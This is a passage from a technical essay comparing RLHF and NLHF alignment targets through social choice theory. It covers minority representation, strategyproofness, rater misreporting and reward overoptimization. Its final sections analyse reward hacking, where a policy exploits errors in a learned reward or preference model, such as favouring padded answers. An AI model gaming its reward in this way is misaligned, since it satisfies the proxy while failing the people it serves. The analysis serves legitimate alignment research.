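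A response can lose probability even when the only change is that more people prefer it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list maximal lotteries among the rules that violate monotonicity, the condition that a response never becomes less likely because raters move it up their rankings. Suppose B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by a margin of 0.1. Each response then has a probability of one third. If some raters move C above B and raise that margin to 0.2, C's probability falls to a quarter and A's rises to a half. A gains because these raters have weakened B, the only response that beats A.

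### Two camps

Suppose there are only two answers, and 51 raters prefer A while 49 prefer B. Without a KL penalty, NLHF and RLHF both give A every time. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) has an example with three options and 900 voters, of whom 600 rank option 1 first and 300 rank it last. The maximal lottery always picks option 1, so a third of the voters get their last choice every time.

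A KL penalty softens this result, but how much depends mainly on the reference policy and little on how many raters prefer B. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, NLHF gives B 47.5 per cent of the time. If the reference policy gives B only 5 per cent of the time, NLHF gives it 4.5 per cent of the time, although nearly half of the raters prefer it.

The harm also depends on whether the same people lose each time. Suppose 100 raters split 51 to 49 on each of 100 questions. If the splits are unrelated, everyone gets their preferred answer about half the time. If the same 49 people lose every time, they never get theirs. The win rates are the same in both cases, so a target based on them can't prevent the second.

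Something like this happens in real votes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied the rule to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), treating each chatbot as an option. The maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers split the votes into four groups by prompt language, this choice performed considerably worse for some languages.

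They also give a simplified case with three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both of the others and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 per cent to 20. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 by the same majorities. If English speakers cast 49 per cent of the votes, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5 per cent each. If they cast 51 per cent, it always selects model 1. The probability of model 3, which 80 per cent of Spanish speakers prefer to model 1, therefore falls from about half to zero. The smooth changes in the example from Munos and colleagues occur only while the cycle lasts. When a majority changes sides and breaks the cycle, the target can jump just as RLHF does.

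Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate that any group would give the policy against any opponent. In the two-language case, with full protection for both groups, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. The lowest win rate among Spanish speakers rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and among English speakers it falls from 50 to 40. On the LMArena votes, the robust lottery spreads its probability over four models. To use the method, developers need to know which group cast each vote. Under full protection, a group's size makes no difference, so a group with a thousandth of the voters can change the result as much as a group with half of them.

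### How often the target mixes responses

The exact NLHF target gives only the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if there is none, and barring ties, the target mixes at least three responses. Barring ties, then, raters who are divided between only two answers never get a mixture. The target also gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set, even if one of them is a minority's favourite.

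The paper argues that a Condorcet winner is unlikely when there are many responses. In its model, each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing a response at random from those that remain, and responses with larger weights are more likely to come up early. If the number of raters is fixed and the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With m raters and n responses, it shrinks roughly in proportion to

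n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of raters, rounded up. With three raters this is one over the square root of n, so having 100 times as many responses makes a winner about a tenth as likely. The paper concludes that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without a KL penalty.

That conclusion depends heavily on having a small panel. In this model, the chance that a random rater ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population's majority preferences therefore have no cycles, and the response with the largest weight beats all the others. Suppose one response has twice the weight of every other. A panel of three would vote against it in 26 per cent of comparisons, so with enough rivals it would almost certainly lose to at least one. A panel of 1,001 would almost certainly prefer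 it to each of a million rivals. The paper proves that if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, NLHF settles on a single response, just as RLHF does. In this model, then, a mixture usually arises because the developer asked too few people.

Cycles are uncommon with only three responses. When the researchers drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6 per cent of the resulting populations had a cycle.

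Measurements from real data are hard to apply here. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the voters were metrics such as accuracy and running time, and a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models choose inconsistently between pairs of options, in a way that a mixture of several consistent rankings could explain. Neither result is about people. The LMArena votes come from people, and one model beat all the others there, but those votes combine a great many prompts. To measure how often a single prompt lacks a winner, researchers would need many people to compare the same set of answers, and most preference datasets don't have such comparisons.

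Political questions may be especially unlikely to produce a mixture. If the possible answers run from left to right and people like an answer less the further it is from their favourite, their preferences are single-peaked. Majorities then can't form a cycle, and the winner is the median rater's favourite. If 35 per cent of raters favour the answer on the left, 30 per cent the one in the centre and 35 per cent the one on the right, the model always gives the centre answer and 70 per cent of raters never get their favourite. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proves that a small set of rankings can't always preserve a large population's pairwise proportions, but can if preferences are single-peaked. A majority-based target therefore leaves both wings unrepresented in a setting where a small set of rankings could represent them.

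### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues want a response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability to be at least some positive fraction α of that share. If α is 1, the probability equals the share. If α is 0.5, a response that 40 per cent of raters rank first must appear at least 20 per cent of the time. RLHF and NLHF both violate the axiom for every positive α. Another axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

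Random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn rater's first choice, achieves an α of 1, but developers can't compute it from win rates. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. The win rates are identical, even though nobody ranks B first in the first population and half the raters do in the second.

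Win rates limit how many raters can rank a response first. Those raters choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to that limit. For the five raters, the lowest win rates are 60 per cent for blue, 40 for red and 0 for green. These add up to 100 per cent, so the model answers blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent, as random dictatorship would.

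The method is less accurate when there is a popular second choice. The lowest win rates of the three retirement poems are 45, 40 and 55 per cent, which add up to 140 per cent.

| Poem | Raters who rank it first (%) | NLHF, no KL penalty (%) | Proportional method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0 | 32 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 29 |
| C | 15 | 100 | 39 |

C still gets far more than its share, but A and B each get 71 per cent of theirs. Developers can calculate this guarantee (100 divided by 140) without knowing anyone's first choice.

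The guarantee can become very weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues proved that no method based on win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share in every population, where M is the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, this limit is 0.2 per cent of a response's share.

Paraphrases can cause this. In the example where 51 raters prefer A and 49 prefer B, suppose A is replaced with ten paraphrases that every rater considers equally good. Each paraphrase then has a lowest win rate of 50 per cent, and B's is 49 per cent. B's probability falls from 49 per cent to 9 per cent, although no rater has changed their mind about the substance. To prevent this, developers would first have to merge paraphrases, as with the maximal lottery.

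The axiom is also incompatible with Condorcet-consistency, because a policy that always gives the Condorcet winner never gives the responses that other people rank first. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability towards responses whose lowest win rate against any other response is higher. When this setting is at its maximum, the method always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

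Tests of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. The table shows results for the proportional method without any shift towards the winner. In the last column, 1 means that every response or group got at least its full share, and 0 means that at least one got nothing.

| Data | Method | Win rate (%) | Lowest fraction of its share that any response or group got |
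|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 77.8 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 77.1 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional | 59.9 | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 85.7 | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 61.6 | 0.09 |
| Answers by expertise | DPO | 77.0 | 0.13 |
| Answers by expertise | Proportional | 76.1 | 0.14 |
| Answers by style | DPO | 84.8 | 0.38 |
| Answers by style | Proportional | 84.0 | 0.50 |

The film results show a large trade-off, although both measures exaggerate the contrast. The win rate is measured against a film chosen at random, which is the quantity that RLHF maximises. The last column depends only on the film that a method treats worst, so a method scores 0 if it ignores a film with a single fan. On the two sets of open-ended answers, the proportional method lost less than one point of win rate, but for expertise it gained almost nothing. In those tests the AI model GPT-4.1 made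 the comparisons and sorted the answers, which added noise. None of the language-model tests included NLHF. Kim and colleagues estimate that the proportional method needs about as much computation as RLHF, which is more than DPO needs.

Developers might hope to get proportional answers by changing the payoffs of the NLHF game instead. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* examines games that replace each win rate t with a payoff Ψ(t). Such a game always selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when

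Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2

This condition is easy to meet, so the winner stays the same even when the estimated win rates have large errors, provided that each estimate is on the correct side of one half. But it also means that changing the payoff within these limits doesn't help a 49 per cent minority. Giving up Condorcet-consistency doesn't solve the problem either. The paper proves that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a single equilibrium that matches a chosen target policy, even if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probabilities directly from the win rates instead of solving a game.

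### The majoritarian reply

Proportional sampling sometimes gives people answers that most of them reject. If 10 per cent of raters prefer a response that recommends antibiotics for a cold, a proportional model recommends antibiotics to one user in ten. Neither proportional sampling nor a majority-based target distinguishes mistaken beliefs from differences in values, but a majority-based target gives the mistaken answer only if the mistake is common enough to win comparisons.

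Even the minority may gain little from random dictatorship. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) criticises the method with an example in which three fifths of voters rank option *a* first, one fifth *b* and one fifth *c*. Random dictatorship picks *a* only 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the voters who prefer *b* or *c* all rank *a* second. Those who prefer *b* then have a one-fifth chance of getting it and the same chance of getting *c*, their last choice. Compared with always getting *a*, they benefit on average only if they value *a* at less than halfway between *c* and *b*.

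Proportional sampling also satisfies fewer people. If users are divided 90 to 10, as raters are, a model that always gives the majority's answer satisfies 90 per cent of them. A proportional model satisfies 90 per cent of the majority and 10 per cent of the minority, or 82 per cent overall. Strength of preference can't justify the mixture either, because the mixture's average utility lies between the utilities of the two answers. If the minority cared enough to make the mixture better than the majority's answer, always giving the minority's answer would be better still.

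The case for proportional sampling therefore has to rest on fairness, and there is a good fairness argument for it. If everyone values their own camp's answer at 1 and the other camp's at 0, sampling in proportion to the size of the camps maximises Nash welfare, the product of people's expected utilities. Always giving the majority's answer makes that product zero, because everyone in the minority has an expected utility of zero. The argument is strongest when the same people would otherwise lose repeatedly, and weakest when one camp is wrong about the facts.

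A model that could predict which camp a user belonged to would do better than either policy. If it predicted correctly 95 per cent of the time and answered accordingly, it would satisfy 95 per cent of users in both camps. Kim and colleagues note that methods for representing several perspectives generally require each rater's group membership, which developers often don't know.

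## Whether raters can steer the result by misreporting

The examples so far have assumed that raters choose the response they prefer, but a group that expects to lose may do better by lying. Of the 100 raters who compared the retirement poems, 45 like the limerick A best, then the rhyme C, then the free verse B. When everyone is honest, C beats both other poems, so the majority-based target gives C every time. Suppose those 45 raters claim to like C least, a tactic voting theorists call burying.

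| Comparison | Margin when everyone is honest | Margin after the 45 bury C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 | 20 |
| C over A | 10 | 10 |
| C over B | 20 | −70 |

The majorities now form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives A 70 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 20 per cent. If the 45 value A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0, the lie raises their average utility from 0.5 to 0.8. If they instead value C at 0.9, it lowers their average from 0.9 to 0.88, because they now get B one time in ten. Burying helps them whenever they value C at less than 0.875.

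Burying C also takes coordination. If fewer than ten of them do it, C still beats both other poems, so the result doesn't change. If 11 do, a cycle forms, but the model produces A only 6 per cent of the time and B 31 per cent. Raters who value C at 0.5 gain only if at least 16 of them take part.

Under RLHF without a KL penalty, fewer raters need to lie, and they can gain more. C has the highest Borda score, with 115 points to A's 105 and B's 80, and each rater who buries C moves one point from C to B. If between 11 and 24 raters do this, A comes first and the model always gives it. If 26 or more do it, B comes first, so if all 45 lie, they get the poem they like least.

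After all 45 have buried C, the 40 raters who prefer B get their last choice, A, 70 per cent of the time, but they can misreport too. If at least 36 of them claim to like C best, C again beats both A and B. This benefits any of them who value C at more than 0.125.

A KL penalty makes burying less attractive. In the earlier calculation with τ = 0.1, NLHF gave A 33 per cent of the time, B 16 per cent and C 51 per cent. If the 45 bury C, they become 50, 36 and 14 per cent. Burying C then benefits only raters who value it below about 0.45, because the penalty keeps B from becoming rare.

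### What Gibbard's theorem leaves possible

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever they value and whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a deterministic rule with three or more possible winners can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that randomise. It shows that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either consults a single voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2024, *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes*). If the rule must also never pick an option that every voter ranks below the same other option, only random dictatorships are left.

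Gibbard also showed that if a voter swaps two neighbouring options in their ranking, a strategyproof rule can move probability only between those two. The maximal lottery breaks this condition in the poem example, where the 45 raters swapped only B and C but A's probability rose from 0 to 70 per cent.

Two rules that satisfy this condition need only pairwise comparisons. The randomised Borda rule chooses each response with probability proportional to its Borda score. The randomised Copeland rule chooses each response with probability proportional to the number of majority contests it wins. The table shows the percentage of the time each rule chooses A, B and C.

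| Rule | Everyone honest (A / B / C) | The 45 bury C (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 / 0 / 100 | 70 / 10 / 20 |
| Highest Borda score | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 45 / 40 / 15 | 45 / 40 / 15 |
| Randomised Borda | 35 / 27 / 38 | 35 / 42 / 23 |
| Randomised Copeland | 33 / 0 / 67 | 33 / 33 / 33 |

Under the last three rules, burying never helps A. Under randomised Borda and randomised Copeland, it only moves probability from C to B, and the 45 raters prefer C to B.

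Randomised Borda and randomised Copeland would be useless for a language model, however. Brandt and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m when there are m options, which is 0.2 per cent for 1,000 possible responses. The two rules give no response more than this, even if every rater ranks it first, and they spread the rest of the probability over responses that nobody wants.

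Mixing in some random dictatorship doesn't avoid the problem. Brandt and colleagues also proved that if a strategyproof rule guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of α, it must sometimes give a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1) to a response that everyone ranks below another. This approaches α as the number of responses, m, grows. A developer who insists on strategyproofness and on never choosing such responses can only use random dictatorship, which can't be computed from win rates.

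### When a Condorcet winner is safe

Gibbard's theorem applies when raters may submit any rankings, but majority rule is strategyproof if the reported rankings always produce a Condorcet winner. If C wins when everyone reports honestly, a rater who prefers A to C has already voted for A in that comparison, so lying can't make A beat C. At most, the rater could replace C with something they like less.

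*Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) shows that this is essentially the largest set of rankings for which strategyproof rules other than random dictatorships exist. But the condition must hold for false rankings as well as honest ones, and developers can't stop raters from submitting rankings that create a cycle. The 45 gained without making A beat C, because removing C's win over B turned a certain result into a lottery.

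Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, obtained a more favourable result by changing what counts as a gain. In his model, when one response is drawn from each of two lotteries, a rater prefers the lottery more likely to produce the response they like better. His rule is the older form of the maximal lottery, which considers only which response wins each majority contest, not the margin. He proved that no rater has an incentive to misreport when there is a Condorcet winner. No rule that always selects Condorcet winners can prevent groups from gaining by misreporting in general, but his does when preferences lie along one dimension, such as left to right in politics.

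The retirement poems meet that condition, with C between A and B. After the 45 raters bury C, Hoang's rule picks each poem a third of the time. Compared with always getting C, these raters get a poem they prefer a third of the time and one they like less a third of the time, so by his measure they gain nothing. Under the form of the maximal lottery that NLHF uses, they get a better poem 70 per cent of the time and a worse one only 10 per cent, so his theorem doesn't rule out gains from misreporting under NLHF.

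Developers who keep only the majority's verdict on each pair are in effect using Hoang's rule. Burying then raises the expected utility of the 45 if they value C below 0.5, instead of below 0.875. But 11 raters are now enough to produce the full effect, because the size of B's win over C no longer matters.

By Hoang's measure, honest raters also can't do better by abstaining when the target is a maximal lottery that takes margins into account, as the NLHF target is. The lottery that results with a rater's votes beats or ties the one that results without them when those votes are counted, and loses to or ties it when they aren't. The two counts differ only by this rater's votes, so those votes can't favour the lottery that results from abstaining.

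Raters can sometimes gain a little expected utility by staying away. Suppose a population has the margins that followed the burying, but everyone is honest. Five more raters then join who like A best, then C, then B. Their votes lower A's probability from 70 to 68 per cent and raise C's from 20 to 26. If they value C at 0.1, voting lowers their expected utility from 0.72 to 0.71.

### The price of making RLHF strategyproof

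Some versions of RLHF fit a separate reward function to each rater and then combine them, which gives raters other ways to manipulate the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a rater's value for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. It proves that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under two existing methods. These are Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises average reward while allowing for estimation error, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

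One of their examples has two raters, two answers and two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. The first answer scores 0.5 on both. The second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth, so the first answer wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If the accuracy rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75. The second answer then wins, which raises this rater's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the other's from 0.5 to 0.

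A single rater can also make the average reward almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose 100 raters care mildly about accuracy, each giving it a hundredth of the largest weight the method allows. Another rater wants an answer that is useless to everyone else and full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. By claiming to care about bullet points as much as the method allows, this rater can match the combined weight of the other 100. A slight edge in bullet points then decides the result, and average reward falls almost to zero.

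This attack works because the method uses the size of each rater's weights as reported. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length, as Ge and colleagues do, would stop it. But even with scaling, the rater who pretended to dislike warmth would make the second answer win, by about 0.53 to 0.50.

Fully preventing raters from gaining by misreporting can greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves only 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. Their proof uses a population in which each rater has a different favourite and everyone has the same second choice. Suppose there are 100 raters, each favourite is worth 1 to one rater and nothing to the others, and the shared second choice is worth 0.99 to everyone. Random dictatorship, which selects the favourite of a randomly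 chosen rater, gives an average reward of 0.01, while the second choice would give 0.99.

A majority-based target would always choose the shared second choice here, since it beats each favourite by 99 votes to 1. At least 50 raters would have to lie to reverse any of those results, so the target is hard to manipulate in this population, although it is not strategyproof. It is also far better here than the strategyproof rule.

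The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, settles for approximate strategyproofness. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights the data allow. Exaggeration has little effect because a rater who is already above the median can't raise it by claiming to be even further above. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to

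κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and κ is smaller when those comparisons cover the possible policies well. The result assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which would fail if, for example, warmer answers were always longer.

The paper also concludes that the method approaches the best possible average reward as raters and comparisons increase. This conclusion relies on the median weight approaching the mean, which may not happen when strong preferences are concentrated on one side. If a third of raters prefer A by 4 points and the rest prefer B by 1.2, the mean favours A and the median favours B, however many raters there are. The median resists exaggeration because, like a majority vote, it ignores how strongly the people on each side feel.

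### Exaggeration and the limits of a vote

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which ordinary RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that raters can't get a result they prefer by misreporting. The paper assumes that raters always pick the response they value more, so their choices show which response they prefer but not how strongly. It also assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. Finally, it assumes that the model faces the same questions in training and in use, that each question is a choice between two answers, and that the model picks each answer with the probability implied by the fitted scores.

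On average, such a model affects each person's welfare exactly as if it picked a random rater for each question and followed that rater's choice. Raters can do no better than choose what they prefer, because they cannot exaggerate and a false choice only makes an answer they like less more likely.

This doesn't contradict the example in which between 11 and 24 raters manipulated RLHF. Suppose the model repeatedly draws two of the retirement poems at random and picks one at the fitted odds. Because the Bradley–Terry fit matches each poem's average win rate, the model gives A 35 per cent of the time, B 27 and C 38, as under the randomised Borda rule. Raters could manipulate RLHF once training went further and made the model always give the top-scoring poem. Developers usually push a model towards high scores, so the theorem describes a milder form of RLHF than the one they use.

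In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare when a few people care strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four datasets on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But they used the Bradley–Terry model to infer how much each person cared from that person's choices, so someone who chose consistently would appear to care a lot.

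That inference matters for NLHF too, because its guarantee about average utility depends on people being less consistent when they barely care. But a rater who wants more influence has no reason to be inconsistent. In the five-rater example at β = 5, red won because the three who slightly preferred blue often picked red. Those three could click blue every time without lying about which colour they prefer. Blue would then win, and average utility would fall from 0.94 to 0.6.

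Raters can exaggerate more directly when they are asked for numbers. Suppose 70 raters prefer red to blue by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 30 prefer blue to red by 0.3. Red leads by 21 points to 9. If the 30 claim a difference of 1, blue leads by 30 to 21. A majority vote would have chosen red by 70 to 30, however strong the raters claimed their preferences were.

If the 70 exaggerate as well, red leads by 70 to 30, the same as in a majority vote. So with two responses and a capped scale, the damage comes from some raters exaggerating while others report honestly. Without a cap, one person can outbid everyone else. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's stated payments by the standard deviation of those payments, which removes the benefit of exaggerating them all by the same factor. But a rater could still gain influence over one prompt by reporting almost no preference on the others.

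Defenders of voting are right that a vote limits each rater's influence and an uncapped payment does not. But a vote limits only how far one rater can move a margin, and near a tie, a small change in the margin can reverse the model's answer.

### How much a group can gain

Kim and colleagues propose an axiom that limits the outcome directly. Suppose a share w of raters rank a response first and then misreport their preferences however they like. The axiom, population-bounded manipulability, requires the probability of that response to be at most

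γ₁w + γ₂

where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can then get its favourite every time only if it includes all of the raters. The axiom doesn't remove the incentive to lie, but it limits how overrepresented a group can become by lying.

RLHF and NLHF both violate the axiom for every choice of the constants. In the example for NLHF, three groups of almost equal size favour A, B and C respectively, and each is indifferent between the other two responses. A's group is one percentage point larger than a third of the raters, B's is one point smaller, and C's is exactly a third. If everyone answers honestly, A is the Condorcet winner. If C's group falsely claims always to prefer B to A, the majorities form a cycle and the model gives C 94 per cent of the time. This share approaches 100 per cent as the groups become more equal in size.

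In the example for RLHF, 30 per cent of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, A, C and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score. If the 45 per cent falsely rank A last, B has the highest score and the model always gives B. If the model followed a maximal lottery instead, then after the same misreport it would give B 40 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent.

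Kim and colleagues designed a proportional method that gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. Under this method, a group that makes up a share w of the raters can never raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2. A third of the raters can therefore raise their favourite to at most two thirds, and usually less. With the retirement poems, 45 per cent of raters rank A first. If they rank C lower than they really do, A's probability rises from 32 to 45 per cent, which equals their share of the raters. They gain from this only if they value C below about 0.53.

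Kim and colleagues also found that, in their film rankings, one group's misreporting raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with a slight shift towards the majority winner. NLHF is therefore much less manipulable on this dataset than its worst case suggests. One likely reason is that burying a Condorcet winner has no effect until it reverses a majority, while every false vote lowers a Borda score.

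These figures come from simulated misreporting, and nobody knows how often real raters do it. A hired rater usually sees a few random pairs, doesn't know how others voted and has little stake in the result, so organised burying seems unlikely. The raters would also have to mark some clearly better answers as worse. A developer could catch this with test questions about facts, but not about matters of taste.

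Public rankings of chatbots are more exposed to misreporting, because anyone can vote and a company benefits when its model comes first. Someone who recognises a rival model's writing style could vote against it in every pairing. With a maximal lottery, those votes would not change the result as long as the rival kept a majority against every other model. They would matter most when the leading models were almost tied.

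## Whether the target resists reward overoptimization

A majority-based target can go wrong even if every rater answers honestly. A language model produces far more answers than people can compare, so developers usually train a second model to predict the raters' choices and then optimise the language model against those predictions. Reward overoptimization happens when they optimise so far that predicted quality keeps rising while real quality falls.

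Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

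Majority-based training is not immune to overoptimization. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO, a self-play method that aims at the maximal lottery, for nine rounds, its results improved for three rounds and then got worse. Defenders of majority-based training can still argue that it resists overoptimization better than RLHF does, because it needs no reward model, a preference model depends less on which responses the raters compared, and a win rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

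### Optimising preferences without a reward

Munos and colleagues write that optimising preferences directly has "the potential to avoid reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, but developers fit that model to a limited number of choices too. Training then approaches the preference model's equilibrium, even where the model is mistaken. If the model wrongly predicts that some response beats every other, that response becomes the Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the policy gives it every time.

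A preference model may be harder to exploit than a reward model in one respect. A single inflated score can put a bad response at the top of a reward model's ranking, while a preference model would have to get that response's comparison with each rival wrong. If these errors are unrelated, they are unlikely to all favour the same response. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can predict choices more accurately by comparing two responses directly than by using Bradley–Terry scores.

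However, one mistaken comparison can bring a bad response into the mixture. Suppose A is a correct answer, B is a correct answer with a small omission, and C is fluent but wrong. Raters prefer A to B by a margin of 0.2 and B to C by 0.8, and they strongly prefer A to C. The preference model gets the first two margins right but predicts that C beats A by 0.1. The maximal lottery for the resulting cycle picks A 73 per cent of the time, C 18 per cent and B 9 per cent. A reward model can't represent the cycle, so it averages the mistake with C's heavy loss to B. If it learned from the same three win rates, with each pair equally common, it would score B highest, and B is only slightly worse than A.

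A preference model's mistakes are also often correlated. If the model favours length, it errs in the same direction whenever it compares a long answer with a short one, so a padded answer can beat every alternative.

Developers could avoid the problem by asking raters for new comparisons throughout training. Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, where an agent learns a sequence of actions. Their algorithm, SPO, learned directly from a simulated rater's choices, while the other method repeatedly fitted a reward model to them. When the preferences followed a single reward, SPO needed fewer samples than the reward-model method. When the researchers flipped some of the choices at random, the two methods did about equally well. When the preferences formed a cycle, SPO consistently found the right mixture of options, while the reward-model method always settled on one.

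These results show that SPO can handle noise and cycles, but they don't test whether a majority-based target resists overoptimization, because SPO had no learned model to exploit. Training a language model the same way would be expensive. Wu and colleagues trained SPPO on about 60,000 prompts with five sampled responses each, so people would have had to compare roughly 600,000 pairs. The researchers instead used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to train policies with seven or eight billion.

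### When training moves beyond the data

A reward model's scores depend on the comparison pool, so they can become misleading even if the model fits its data perfectly. In the five-rater example, the model would still score red above blue after the policy had stopped answering green, even though most of the raters prefer blue to red. RLHF also does worse when the comparison pool doesn't match the reference policy, for a similar reason.

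Munos and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a preference model's prediction for two responses is the share of people who prefer the first, whichever policy wrote them. Developers could then keep one preference model between rounds of training and add new comparisons to it, whereas they would have to refit a reward model each time.

Munos and colleagues add that real preference models may still depend on the data, because their accuracy varies with how many similar comparisons the developer collected. Training pushes the policy towards responses that are rare in the data, where the preference model has to compare two unfamiliar texts and may do badly even if it predicts ordinary comparisons well. For example, if raters compared answers of about 1,700 characters, their choices are weak evidence about which of two 3,400-character answers is better.

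This is one reason Munos and colleagues give for adding a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near responses that the preference model can evaluate. Tang and colleagues give the same reason. Both groups therefore accept that a majority-based method needs protection from errors in its preference model.

### What the ceiling on win rates prevents

A Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit. If a response's predicted win rate over another rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, its lead in score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. If a response wins every comparison in the data, its best-fitting score is infinite.

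Together with a KL penalty, the ceiling on win rates limits how much NLHF can promote any response. To see why, let π* be the equilibrium policy and π_ref the reference policy, and consider moving a little probability from response z to response y. The win rate against π* changes in proportion to P(y ≻ π*) − P(z ≻ π*). The penalty changes in proportion to τ times the logarithm of how far y has already gained on z, compared with the reference policy. At equilibrium, neither this move nor its reverse can help, so the two changes must be equal:

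P(y ≻ π*) − P(z ≻ π*) = τ · log[ (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) / (π*(z) / π_ref(z)) ]

Each response's probability is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so training can't multiply the odds of y against z by more than e^(1/τ). RLHF uses the difference in scores instead, which has no upper bound, so the odds can grow without limit.

The strength of this protection depends heavily on τ. The odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the low end of the usual range for RLHF and DPO, the limit is above 10^43, too high to matter in practice.

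Suppose a preference model mistakenly predicts that a useless response beats every other response 99.9 per cent of the time, and that the other responses all tie with each other. The reference policy gives the useless response once in a million answers. At τ = 0.1, NLHF raises this to about one in 7,000. At the same τ, RLHF with Bradley–Terry scores that imply the same win rates gives the useless response practically every time. Scores differ by more than win rates do, so a fairer comparison might use τ = 0.4 for RLHF, but RLHF would still give it 97 per cent of the time.

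The ceiling on win rates therefore does help, because it bounds the training signal. But a developer can get the same protection without a game by using each response's predicted win rate against the reference policy as its reward. The useless response then has a reward of 0.999 and the others have about 0.5, so at τ = 0.1 its frequency again rises to about one in 7,000. Reward clipping, which Oko and colleagues analysed, also limits how much training can promote a response.

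With either method, the protection disappears quickly as the penalty weakens. The useless response makes up about 2 per cent of answers at τ = 0.05, 94 per cent at τ = 0.03 and nearly all at τ = 0.01.

The penalty also limits how far the whole policy can move. At equilibrium, switching to the reference policy can't be worthwhile, even though it would avoid the penalty, so the KL distance from the reference policy is at most 1/(2τ). This limit is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 50 at τ = 0.01. The same limit applies to the reward based on win rates against the reference policy.

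### Competing against a moving opponent

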